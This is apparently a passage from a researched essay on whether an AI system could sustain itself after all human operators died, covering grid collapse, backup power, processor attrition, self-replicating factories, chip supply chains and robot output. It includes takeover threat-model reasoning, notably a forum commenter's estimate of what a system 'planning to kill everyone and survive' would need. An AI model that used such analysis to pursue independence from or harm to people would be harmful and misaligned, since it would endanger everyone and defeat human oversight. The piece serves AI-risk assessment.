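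In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that in an economy with highly capable AI, it hardly matters if a small share of tasks still needs people. If people must still do one task in 20, he reasons, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. By then, he expects, somebody will probably have automated the remaining task.

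His argument works only while there are people to move into the work that isn't automated. Without them, one task in 20 goes undone, and if that task is essential, the other 19 stop too. A 5% gap that could be a minor problem for a growing economy could therefore permanently shut down a system whose operators have died.

Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to cover that remainder. She compares physical work with mental work, where programmers first automated arithmetic, chess and some kinds of search, each with its own method. Models trained on a very broad range of material then became capable of coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. She thinks physical tasks will go the same way. Factory robots are highly specialised and self-driving cars somewhat less so, and she expects later machines to handle mining, construction, maintenance and unfamiliar tasks.

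Her reply also addresses an objection from Clara Collier, the interviewer, that many suppliers far up the chain offer little commercial reason to train an AI system on their particular work. A general-purpose robot wouldn't need separate training for each supplier. It could arrive at the Chilean mine, try the job, do it badly at first and improve.

The disagreement is mostly about whether such robots will arrive soon. Cotra concedes that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but she thinks poor control limits them more than their bodies do, and control is what AI companies are improving fastest. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. As a test, he proposes looking at how many humanoids companies build. If robotics advances quickly but they build few, they are probably still pairing specialised machines with people, and the last 1% will remain.

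A system preparing to operate without people could also reduce what it has to maintain. Lee counts the needs of a whole modern civilisation, but machines don't need farms, clothes or hospitals. The system could use fewer sites, standardise parts, keep large stocks, and rebuild equipment so that simple robots could service it. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor dexterity might manage most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. But the system would still need mines, cables and power lines, often far apart. A robot stationed at a remote mine would need another robot to repair it, so Cotra's answer depends on how long the robots last as well as how much they can do.

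## How long power and data centres last unattended

If every operator vanished at once, an AI system would have to put robots to work before its power ran out, because robots that repair mines and data centres need electricity too. The power could last less than a day or many years, depending mostly on whether the system relies on a public grid.

Commenters on a forum about AI risk disagree about how long power would last without people. One expects grids to collapse within days, leaving an AI system without electricity in two weeks at most. Another points out that hydroelectric and nuclear plants can run by themselves for weeks or months, and that an AI system needs only one working site. A third imagines that everyone dies suddenly while a brilliant AI is running on one chip, connected to a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels to run more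 copies of the AI. The first commenter had overlooked that this AI didn't use the grid, and agreed that in that case it could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

### How long power plants run by themselves

The fullest set of estimates comes from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, written by Una, a power-plant engineer on the staff of the newspaper column The Straight Dope. Answering a reader's question about a horror film, she estimated how long each main type of plant in the United States and Canada would keep running unattended. The piece dates from the years after the August 2003 blackout in North America, and its figures are guesses based on experience rather than measurements.

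| Type of plant | Fuel within reach | Estimated time unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 8 to 24 hours or more in the bunkers that feed the boilers | 12 to 18 hours |
| Gas turbine with a steam stage | 1 to 3 days of pipeline pressure | 1 to 2 days |
| Simple gas turbine | 1 to 3 days of pipeline pressure | About 3 days |
| Nuclear | About 500 days between refuellings | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Weeks or months of water behind the dam | Days or weeks |

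In August 2026, American coal plants held enough fuel for about 119 to 125 days, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). But most of it lies in a pile outdoors, and someone has to drive the bulldozer that pushes it towards the boilers. The American military's design handbook *MIL-HDBK-1003/7* recommends bunkers inside the plant that hold enough coal for 96 hours at full load, which is more than Una found in practice. Even full bunkers might not keep a plant running for long, because in Una's experience a coal plant raises a critical alarm that needs some response from an operator every one to three hours.

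Gas turbines need little attention, and at a plant where Una worked, they ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. But few gas plants store gas, so they depend on compressors to maintain pipeline pressure, and some of these run on electricity. Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. natural gas pipelines vulnerable to electric outages* explains that electric compressors are usually too large for on-site backup power to be practical. A blackout in one place can therefore cut off gas to power plants further along the pipeline, and to AI data centres that use pipeline gas to generate their own electricity.

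The nuclear estimate came from two plant operators. Ordinary operating records can't confirm it, because owners can't leave a commercial reactor unattended. American rules for newer commercial reactors, for example, require owners to keep an approved level of staffing until the plant has closed permanently and its fuel has been removed from the reactor, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

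### Why the grid would probably fail before its plants

Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours, an unstable system within 12, and darkness across most of the United States and Canada within 24. Several types of plant in the table could run for longer, but they would probably stop too because they share a grid. All the large generators on a grid turn in step, and supply must match demand from moment to moment. When supply falls short, the frequency of the current drops. If it drops too far, plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse.

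Grid operators also have to manage voltage. It tends to rise on lightly loaded power lines, and operators lower it with devices such as shunt reactors, which are large coils that they connect to the line. If everyone died, offices and factories would soon use much less power, so high voltage could be one of the first problems. New York's grid operators faced a mild version of this problem during the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020. They had to concentrate on keeping voltage within safe limits because daytime demand was unusually low, according to *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) by NYISO, the state's grid operator.

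High voltage also brought down the grids of Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Wind and solar plants in Spain had been helping to hold the voltage down. As some of them reduced their output or disconnected, the voltage rose and more disconnected. The system lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which analyses the official investigation.

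Every control room was staffed that day. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, Spain had connected only about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand but didn't have time. Automatic defences cut off customers as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of power and couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

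This evidence supports both sides of the forum dispute. A large grid can go from normal operation to total collapse in under two minutes. But people were too slow to prevent the collapse, and the investigators recommended automatic switching, so an AI system with access to the controls might run the grid's second-by-second operation better than people do. One commenter expected AI systems to do this, or at least to shut most of the grid down in an orderly way and keep the parts they needed.

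Una considered a similar case, in which human operators have some warning. They could split the grid into separate islands, so that one plant's failure didn't shut down others, and turn off alarms that would stop a plant unnecessarily. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more before they needed fuel, and hydroelectric plants until an essential part wore out. An AI system that controlled the plants' software could take many of the same steps. It could not trim trees, though, and overgrown trees touching power lines in Ohio helped to start the 2003 blackout.

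The Iberian records suggest that nuclear plants could not carry on for weeks by themselves. When the grid failed, all four Spanish reactors that were running shut down automatically because the frequency had dropped, according to the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) from CSN, Spain's nuclear regulator. A reactor's 500 days of fuel are no use after the grid collapses unless engineers have designed the plant to run in isolation. A reactor also needs power for cooling after it shuts down. At Trillo, which had stopped for refuelling, one backup diesel generator failed to start and another took over. With nobody to bring more diesel, the generators would eventually stop, and a reactor that had been running recently could overheat. An AI data centre built next to a nuclear plant would then have no electricity and would be at risk from the reactor.

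### Restarting a dead grid

A blackout would be permanent if nobody could restart the grid. Most power plants need electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and controls that start them (US Department of Energy, 2019). After a total blackout, operators therefore begin with "black-start" plants, often hydroelectric ones, that can start without outside power. They use these to power small areas, gradually add other plants and customers while keeping supply and demand balanced, and then join the areas together.

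Spain and Portugal had help from neighbouring grids. Operators restored a line from France 11 minutes after the collapse and one from Morocco 20 minutes later, according to ENTSO-E's timeline (2025). Several Spanish hydroelectric plants began their black-start procedures within the first hour. Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid just after midnight, and Spain at about 04:00. Spain's national grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that 99.95% of the country's demand had been restored by 07:00.

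Even so, several Spanish regions could not restart on their own and had to draw power from their neighbours. CSN found that operators often had to repeat steps because their procedures assumed a local blackout with a working grid nearby. Nuclear plants waited between 5 and 15 hours for outside power to return permanently. Trillo's restored supply failed four times that afternoon and evening.

The Iberian restart took place under good conditions, with live grids next door, trained crews at every site, and reserve staff for the night. If all the world's operators vanished, the neighbouring grids would probably fail too, and nobody would go out to a generator that hadn't started. Software can open and close many switches remotely, so an AI system might restore a small area around a hydroelectric dam, but the Iberian experience gives little reason to expect it to restore a country.

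### The control rooms during Covid-19

Grid operators have tested working with very few people, but not with none. In March 2020, 37 employees of New York's grid operator moved into trailers at its two control centres and stayed for eight weeks. They were 31 grid operators, two managers, two people to look after the buildings and two caterers. One centre worked days and the other nights, and the power stayed on in New York. In New England, about 100 workers at the utility National Grid volunteered to live in isolation for 30 days, while 95% of the regional grid operator's staff worked from home, according to WBUR (2020).

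In NYISO's *Wes Yeomans on Staying Calm, Sequestering Operators*, Yeomans, who ran New York's grid operations at the time, said that "the electric system can't run without electric operators". His staff's experience suggests that the control room needs only a few of them. They mostly read screens, make decisions and give instructions, which an AI system could take over relatively easily. But they relied on many more people outside the control room. New England's grid operator, for example, monitors 9,000 miles of high-voltage lines that the utilities' crews maintain. Those crews kept going out during the 2020 lockdowns, so the lockdowns don't show how long the lines would last without them.

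### Backup generators and a single solar site

Data centres are equipped for blackouts of a few hours or days. Batteries power the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and large sites commonly store enough diesel for one or two days. After that, the generators need fuel delivered by tanker truck.

Even if fuel kept arriving, the generator might fail. A study by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, found that a single well-maintained generator has only an 80% chance of supplying power throughout a two-week blackout. Two generators, either of which could carry the load, would raise that to 96% if their failures were independent (1 − 0.2²). But they would probably share a fuel tank, and both would stop if it ran dry. NREL notes elsewhere that the risk of running out of fuel is greatest in long, widespread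 blackouts, and the blackout in this scenario would be extreme in both length and extent.

In another NREL analysis, solar panels with enough storage for 14 days had a better than 95% chance of lasting two weeks, compared with about 80% for diesel, according to pv magazine's *Solar-plus-storage outperforms diesel in US military survival analysis* (2023). Two weeks is a short test of a system that might have to run for 20 years, but solar panels need no fuel deliveries, so their advantage over diesel should grow with time.

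A single site is also much easier to control than a grid. The AI system could monitor every machine on it and switch off some of its own processors on a cloudy day. A national grid operator doesn't have that control over millions of customers, and often can't monitor them. During the Iberian collapse, rooftop solar panels that no operator could monitor or control disconnected by themselves, adding to the imbalance. Solar output that nobody could control then destabilised some of the restarted areas. A fault at an isolated site might stop that site, but it wouldn't spread to others.

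Many household solar systems switch off when the grid fails, so that they don't electrocute repair crews, and a robot or a technician would have to rewire them before they could supply power during an outage. Panels can last 30 years, but the batteries and the inverters, which convert the panels' output for other equipment, often wear out in 10 to 15.

Scale is the larger obstacle. A container of 864 servers that Microsoft ran on the seabed drew 240 kilowatts. If solar panels averaged a fifth of their maximum output, it would need about 1.2 megawatts of panels, plus about 80 megawatt-hours of batteries to store 14 days of power, all of which would fit on a sizeable farm. A one-gigawatt AI data centre would need about 5 gigawatts of panels and 336 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the same protection. An AI system that could run on a few hundred servers could therefore keep running at a purpose-built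 site, or perhaps one it improvised. If it needed an entire gigawatt data centre, it would probably stop when the diesel ran out.

### Cooling and networks

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If pumps or fans stop, a densely packed AI data centre can overheat within minutes, and its processors slow down or switch off to prevent damage. Many sites cool their equipment by evaporating water, which usually comes from a public supply with its own electric pumps. If those pumps stopped, these sites could lose their cooling while their servers still had power. When a pump fails, a spare can take over after an interruption, but if the spare fails too, the loss lasts until someone repairs one of them.

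Network faults would do less damage to any one site. Long-distance cables need powered amplifiers, commonly about every 80 kilometres on land, and most of these would fail soon after the local grid did. An AI system spread over several data centres would then split into groups that couldn't communicate with each other. Each group could keep running if it had the model's weights and enough processors to run them, but it couldn't use the other groups' computing power or request spare parts.

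### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft's Project Natick is the best experiment so far in running servers without maintenance. In June 2018, researchers sank a container of servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands, filled with dry nitrogen instead of air. They planned to leave it for up to five years without maintenance and raised it after just over two. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land.

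TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* reported eight failures among the 855 underwater servers, while TechSpot's *Microsoft ends Project Natick underwater data center experiment* later reported six, compared with eight of 135 on land. The later count fits Microsoft's claim that the underwater failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land. By that count, about 0.3% of the underwater servers failed each year, compared with about 3% on land. With so few failures, two more or two fewer would change the underwater rate by a third.

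Microsoft attributed the difference mainly to the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and to the absence of people to bump into the equipment. The steady temperature of the sea also helped. So for the servers themselves, having nobody around may be an advantage. But people on shore kept the Orkney grid running throughout, and the sea carried away the heat. The servers were also ordinary ones, which run much cooler than the processors in an AI data centre. Microsoft has since ended the project, though the head of its data-centre division said it had worked.

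### Interruptions and dead processors

Failure logs from AI training look much worse. In 2024 Meta described 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty processors caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in their memory caused another 72.

Large training runs are unusually fragile because thousands of processors work on each step together, so one fault can stop them all. Software then finds the faulty machine, swaps in a spare and restarts from the last saved point. Only three of Meta's interruptions needed significant manual work. Two years earlier, when Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 processors, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Automation now handles much of the recovery, but only while spare machines remain. An AI system running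 as many separate copies would lose only the copies on the faulty machine.

The logs don't record how many processors were beyond repair. If all 220 processor and memory faults in the Llama 3 run had been permanent, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its processors a year (220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54). The true rate was probably lower, since a reset fixes some faults.

### A fleet with no spares

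Suppose an AI system has solved its power and cooling problems but can't make or buy new processors. If each surviving processor has the same chance of failing in any year, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number at the start, λ is the yearly loss rate and e is about 2.718. The time until half of them are gone is ln 2 ÷ λ, or 0.693 ÷ λ. At a loss rate of 0.15 a year, that comes to about 4.6 years. The average processor would last 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7 years, which is within the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives for AI chips.

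| Yearly loss rate | Half gone after | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (chips last 6.7 years on average) | 4.6 years | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.09 (all Llama 3 processor and memory faults permanent) | 7.7 years | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.03 (Natick's servers on land) | 23 years | 86% | 74% | 55% |

The highest rate may be too pessimistic for a careful system. Companies often replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but an AI system that couldn't buy new chips would keep the old ones running. One of the forum commenters expects processors to last for decades if they stay cool and free of dust. The lowest rate is probably too optimistic over 20 years, because the formula uses a constant failure rate and failures should become more frequent as fans, capacitors and solder joints wear out.

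The system could also keep running after losing most of its processors. At a loss rate of 0.15 a year, a million processors would still leave about 50,000 after 20 years. If the system ran only 10,000 and kept the rest switched off as spares, it would lose about 1,500 a year, and the reserve could in theory last more than 600 years. Stored electronics also deteriorate, so the reserve would last far less time in practice, but the batteries and inverters would probably run out first. The system would also need robots to replace failed processors, and it could not grow beyond the original million.

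## Making replacement parts and chips from raw materials

Once an AI system had used up its spare processors, batteries and inverters, it would have to make new ones, along with the machines that make them. A production system's closure is the share of the parts, materials and energy it needs that it can produce itself. An AI system with 100% closure could keep going for as long as it had raw materials and energy. This scenario has no outside suppliers, so a system with 96% closure would have no source for the remaining 4%.

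### Von Neumann's machine and its free parts

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on how a machine could build a copy of itself. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) describes his best-known design, a machine that moves around in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, and throws it back if it isn't. After joining all the right parts, it copies its tape into the new machine and switches that machine on. Von Neumann later proved that an idealised machine on a grid of cells could reproduce itself.

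His machine is supplied with ready-made parts, though, which hides most of the difficulty. The NASA team gave the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a stricter standard, under which a factory reaches full closure only if it makes all its own components and all the tools needed to make them.

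### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory that would have to make its own parts, because such a factory could grow exponentially. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an earlier planning exercise about making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. Starting from 100 tonnes of equipment, an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, while a self-replicating one would need less than 20.

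The 1980 design begins with a 100-tonne "seed". Robots dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant separates it into useful materials, and other sections shape parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed is meant to make 100 tonnes of its own components a year. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that the team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much. They estimated that the seed would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts, a range that shows how rough the design was.

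Freitas and Zachary divide closure into matter, energy and information, and a factory that falls short in any of them can't fully copy itself. They calculated matter closure one chemical element at a time. For element n, the factory must process

R = O / (E × I)

kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. Suppose copper makes up 1% of the machinery and 14.4 parts per million of the soil, and the plant recovers 93% of it. The factory then needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery.

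A factory built from only 18 elements needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of its own mass. One that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry needed 2,984 kilograms. Both could get more than 90% of their material from 14 kilograms of soil or less, and nearly all the extra digging was for the last few percent. This would be easier for an AI system on Earth, because ores concentrate many elements and cities contain billions of tonnes of already refined metal.

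A factory with the right elements may still be unable to make the right parts. Every machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own, which may need further machines. Freitas and Zachary's test is how many new parts each part requires on average. If the number is more than one, the list of parts never ends. If it is r, and r is less than 1, a list of N parts grows to N / (1 − r). A list of 1,000 parts would grow to 2,000 if r were 0.5, and to 20,000 if r were 0.95.

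People and machines in the world economy together make all the machines there are, so the list of machines needed to make other machines is finite. But Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

The NASA team didn't prove that its factory could make all its own parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. To prove it could make them all, the team would have had to list every part, which it expected to take tens of thousands of hours. Instead, it argued that four processes could make most common parts: plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining. This argument didn't cover electronics. The appendix allows 7 tonnes for the seed's chip-making equipment, a figure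 from a personal communication.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the team proposed to work up to the full factory in three stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from large ready-made units, then from individual chips, motors and gears. In the third stage, it would build the machines that make those parts. NASA's next leaders chose not to fund the plan.

### How far a stock of parts would go

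Studies of space manufacturing from the same period, cited by Freitas and Zachary, found that 90 to 96% closure was achievable for particular products. The other 4 to 10% would come from Earth as what engineers called "vitamin parts", which included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

An AI system without suppliers could stockpile its vitamins. If a system of mass M doubles n times, it must build (2ⁿ − 1)M of new equipment. If its closure is c, a fraction 1 − c of that equipment has to come from a stock S. The number of doublings it can manage is therefore

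n = log₂(1 + S / ((1 − c)M))

At 96% closure, each 100 tonnes of new equipment uses up 4 tonnes of stock. The table shows how many times a 100-tonne system could double.

| Stock of parts it can't make | 96% closure | 99% closure | 99.9% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tonnes | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 28 tonnes | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| 4,092 tonnes | 10.0 | 12.0 | 15.3 |

Cutting the missing share to a tenth adds at most 3.3 doublings, so only full closure removes the limit. A system that only maintains itself would need far fewer vitamin parts than a growing one. If the 4 tonnes of vitamin parts in a 100-tonne system lasted seven years on average, the system would use about 0.57 tonnes a year. A stock of 28 tonnes would then last 49 years, provided the stored parts didn't deteriorate.

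Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a small spacecraft that would copy part of itself from asteroid material. It could make 47 of each copy's 70 kilograms, and the other 23 would come from Earth. That is about 67% closure, which they round to 70%. The imported parts include computers, sensors, solar cells, laser optics and power cables. The probe can't make its own electronics because the printers needed weigh more than 100 kilograms, more than the probe itself.

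Borgue and Hein found that launching such a probe would become cheaper than launching ordinary ones after about 17 copies. At 75% closure it would take seven copies, and at 90% it would take four. Raising closure from 80 to 90% saved little more, so a space agency would have no strong financial reason to pursue the last few percent, but an AI system whose suppliers had died would have to make those parts too.

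A lighter kit is possible if people keep helping. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate the first robots remotely. The imported machines would build cruder ones from poor local materials, and each later generation would improve on the last. The lunar industry would import its chips until the fifth of six main generations because chip-making equipment is so heavy. Metzger and colleagues warn that as the industry grew, even chips, which are light, would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

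### From quartz to a finished processor

All three designs put off making chips or assume it into a few tonnes of equipment. An AI processor of the kind that fills today's data centres depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers:

| Step | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Furnaces extract silicon from quartz, and chemical plants purify it until foreign atoms are rarer than one in a billion | Many companies make crude silicon, but few make this grade |
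| Wafers | Machines melt the silicon in a crucible of very pure quartz, draw out a single crystal and slice it | Two companies in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, mine most of the crucible quartz, and five companies make most wafers |
| Lithography | Light prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer | Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for the finest patterns |
| Fabrication | Other machines add and remove material, in hundreds of steps over about three months | The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors |
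| Memory | Separate factories make memory chips and stack them | Three companies make nearly all the fast memory for AI processors: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | Machines mount the processor and memory together and connect them with fine wiring | TSMC does most of this work, and the Japanese company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of one insulating film it requires |

In September 2024, Hurricane Helene stopped production at both of Spruce Pine's quartz producers. They restarted within weeks, and stocks further along the supply chain prevented a chip shortage. If nobody had been there to repair the roads and power lines, those stocks would have run out.

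The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and mirrors made by the German company Zeiss direct it onto the wafer. One machine has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tonnes, more than the entire seed factory NASA proposed for the Moon. Even with its whole workforce, ASML can't build enough of these machines to meet demand. They are sold out through 2028, according to Sirois (2026), in *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly*, and some customers already want to secure orders for 2030, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

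An AI system that outlived its operators would inherit the existing machines, and no monopoly could refuse to sell to it. But if only one factory made a part, a single fire or flood could destroy the supply. The knowledge needed to make the part might also exist in only one place.

### Whether older chips would do

An AI system could avoid EUV by making older chip designs. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip that entered service in 2015, was made without EUV. It could do up to 92 trillion simple operations a second on 75 watts. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion on 700 watts. Matching one H100 would take about 21 of the older chips, which together would use a little over twice as much electricity.

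Slower memory widens the gap. The H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory, compared with 34 for the old Google chip. When a language model writes for a single user, the chip must read much of the model's weights for every word, so the Google chip could be about a hundred times slower at this. Attaching more memory or serving many requests together could narrow the gap.

On these figures, giving up EUV would be a serious setback but would not stop an AI system from making usable chips. Karnofsky assumed that a human-level AI would need 10¹⁴ calculations a second, roughly the peak speed of one of the old Google chips. But making that chip still takes precise lithography machines, very pure silicon and most of the other steps in the table.

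Chips that are much easier to make are also far less capable. Intel's 8086 processor, from 1978, had about 29,000 transistors and carried out roughly 330,000 instructions a second. An AI system would need at least 300 million 8086s to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and at two watts each they would draw 600 megawatts. In 2021 the American hobbyist Sam Zeloof made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, but he relied on manufactured wafers and chemicals, and much of his equipment was second-hand.

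A commenter in the forum debate about power supplies suggests electron beams as another way to avoid EUV. They can draw finer patterns than EUV machines can print, and the equipment is far easier to build. Chip companies seldom use them to print wafers because drawing a pattern bit by bit takes far too long. The commenter imagines an AI system filling square kilometres of warehouses with millions of electron-beam machines, which no human business would pay for.

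A system that made processors only to replace worn-out ones might need surprisingly few. Suppose an electron-beam machine takes 60 hours to draw one layer of a wafer, each wafer needs 70 layers, and each finished wafer holds 60 large processors. One machine could draw 146 layers a year, enough for about two wafers or 125 processors. A system that lost 1,500 processors a year would need 12 machines, or 24 if half the chips were faulty. A single EUV machine can print one layer on around 200 wafers an hour, and matching it would take about 12,000 electron-beam machines.

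Slow lithography is therefore a much smaller problem for survival than for growth. But lithography is only one step, and the system would still have to purify silicon, etch and coat the wafers, make memory and build replacement parts for the electron-beam machines. The commenter argues that this minimal supply chain would be much simpler than the existing one, which companies have designed for low cost. That is plausible, but nobody has built such a chain.

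### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In his discussion with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this isn't in the textbooks. AI Impacts pointed to the same kind of tacit knowledge when it argued that an AI system couldn't be confident of skills it had never tested.

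Organisations have lost know-how like this before. In 2000 the United States began a programme to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, which contained a secret material code-named Fogbank. The government had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. When the government built a new plant and followed the old process, the product didn't work properly. Investigators found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that Fogbank needed, and that modern purification removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect record of what they knew would not have been enough to reproduce the material.

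In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and none succeeded from written instructions alone.

Chip companies have found ways to move manufacturing know-how between sites. Intel has a policy called "Copy Exactly!" of reproducing a working factory down to small details, because its engineers can't always tell which details matter. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The factory later produced chips comparable in quality to those made in Taiwan. Both companies already had working factories and people who knew how to run them.

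Cotra has two replies. The first is that AI systems will have learned the work before they need to do it alone. Companies can train them on the job through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by being rewarded for good results, and will want to because AI companies need more chips than TSMC can make. Lee is less sure that this training would be profitable. He expects most routine work in chip factories is already automated, and that people are there mainly to fix machines when something goes wrong. He agrees that building more factories would be profitable, but suspects a shortage of tacit knowledge may be limiting construction.

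If so, the knowledge is valuable to companies for the same reason that it is hard to automate, and they would have a strong motive to record every repair with cameras and sensors. ASML expects AI's effect on chipmaking to unfold over the next 10 to 15 years, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026). This reply does not apply to a system whose operators die before it has finished training on those recordings.

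Cotra's second reply is that a sufficiently capable AI system could work out the job from textbooks and trial and error, even without earlier training. Fogbank offers some support, since investigators did recover a process that nobody fully understood. But they took years, and they had a functioning country to supply them.

Experiments in a chip factory are also slow. If a wafer takes three months to finish and the system must test the finished chip before changing anything, it gets four attempts a year. It could learn faster by testing half-finished wafers and running many experiments at once. Superhuman intelligence would help it choose better experiments, but each one would still use up materials and wear out machines that it might be unable to replace.

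### The smallest starting kit

The smallest system proposed for rebuilding industry is the single chip from the forum debate, with its solar panel and two robots. The proposal assumes that one chip can run a mind as capable as von Neumann's. The commenter behind it points out that students have built crude robots that cost about $20,000 and can cook a meal, and that data centres and homes contain hundreds of millions of usable processors. The commenter expects the AI to run on those processors until it learns to make new ones.

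An AI system that grows by collecting existing processors is another form of von Neumann's original machine, which built copies of itself from ready-made parts around it. Such a system could grow for a long time while making almost none of its own parts. Starting with one processor and collecting 100 million more, it could double about 26 times before it ran out. If it still couldn't make chips by then, its population would shrink as old processors failed.

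Another commenter was more doubtful, and thought that even with control of any 10,000 existing robots, an AI system would find it hard to last more than a few years and eventually make new processors. The commenter suggested that a system planning to kill everyone and survive would need at least a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with human-level abilities. A third replied that millions of unused processors would be sitting in warehouses, so the system might not need to make any for a century or more.

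| Starting kit | What it depends on | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, a solar panel and two robots | Equipment left all over the world | The scavenged chips or robots fail before it can make new ones |
| Data centre, power plant, robot factory and a few dozen robots | Stored materials and salvaged parts | The robot factory can't make all its own parts |
| Borgue and Hein's 70-kilogram probe | 23 kilograms of parts from Earth for each copy | The parts run out |
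| Metzger and colleagues' 12 tonnes | Chips and remote operators from Earth until late generations | Help ends before it can make chips |
| NASA's 100-tonne seed | Lunar soil and sunlight | Some parts prove impossible to make on site |

The weights in the table are a poor guide to which kit would work best without people. NASA's seed is more than a thousand times heavier than Borgue and Hein's probe because it is meant to make everything itself. The single chip needs so little at the start because it relies on factories that people ran before they died.

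Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) argues that a self-replicating probe would have to rebuild a whole industrial base in miniature faster than its own equipment decayed. Repair machines age too, and engineers have almost no experience of machines running for more than about 50 years. The Voyager spacecraft have lasted that long partly because their controllers switched instruments off. An AI system scavenging on Earth could replace a broken robot with another it had found, which no probe can do. But it would still depend on those robots working for the decades, or possibly centuries, that it might need to build a chip industry.

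## Robots and other machines that could replace human hands

An industry without people needs machines that can carry, fit, repair and build things at thousands of sites. The world makes tens of millions of robots a year, but most of them vacuum floors or fly. For Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many of each type companies produced in 2025 and how quickly output had been growing:

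| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Output of humanoid robots is growing the fastest, but this trend is also the least reliable. It is easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than to double an output of half a million. Most buyers also wanted humanoids for research or publicity, because the machines could do little useful work. Denain and Rivière have more trust in the trend for quadrupeds, which companies buy for inspection and security.

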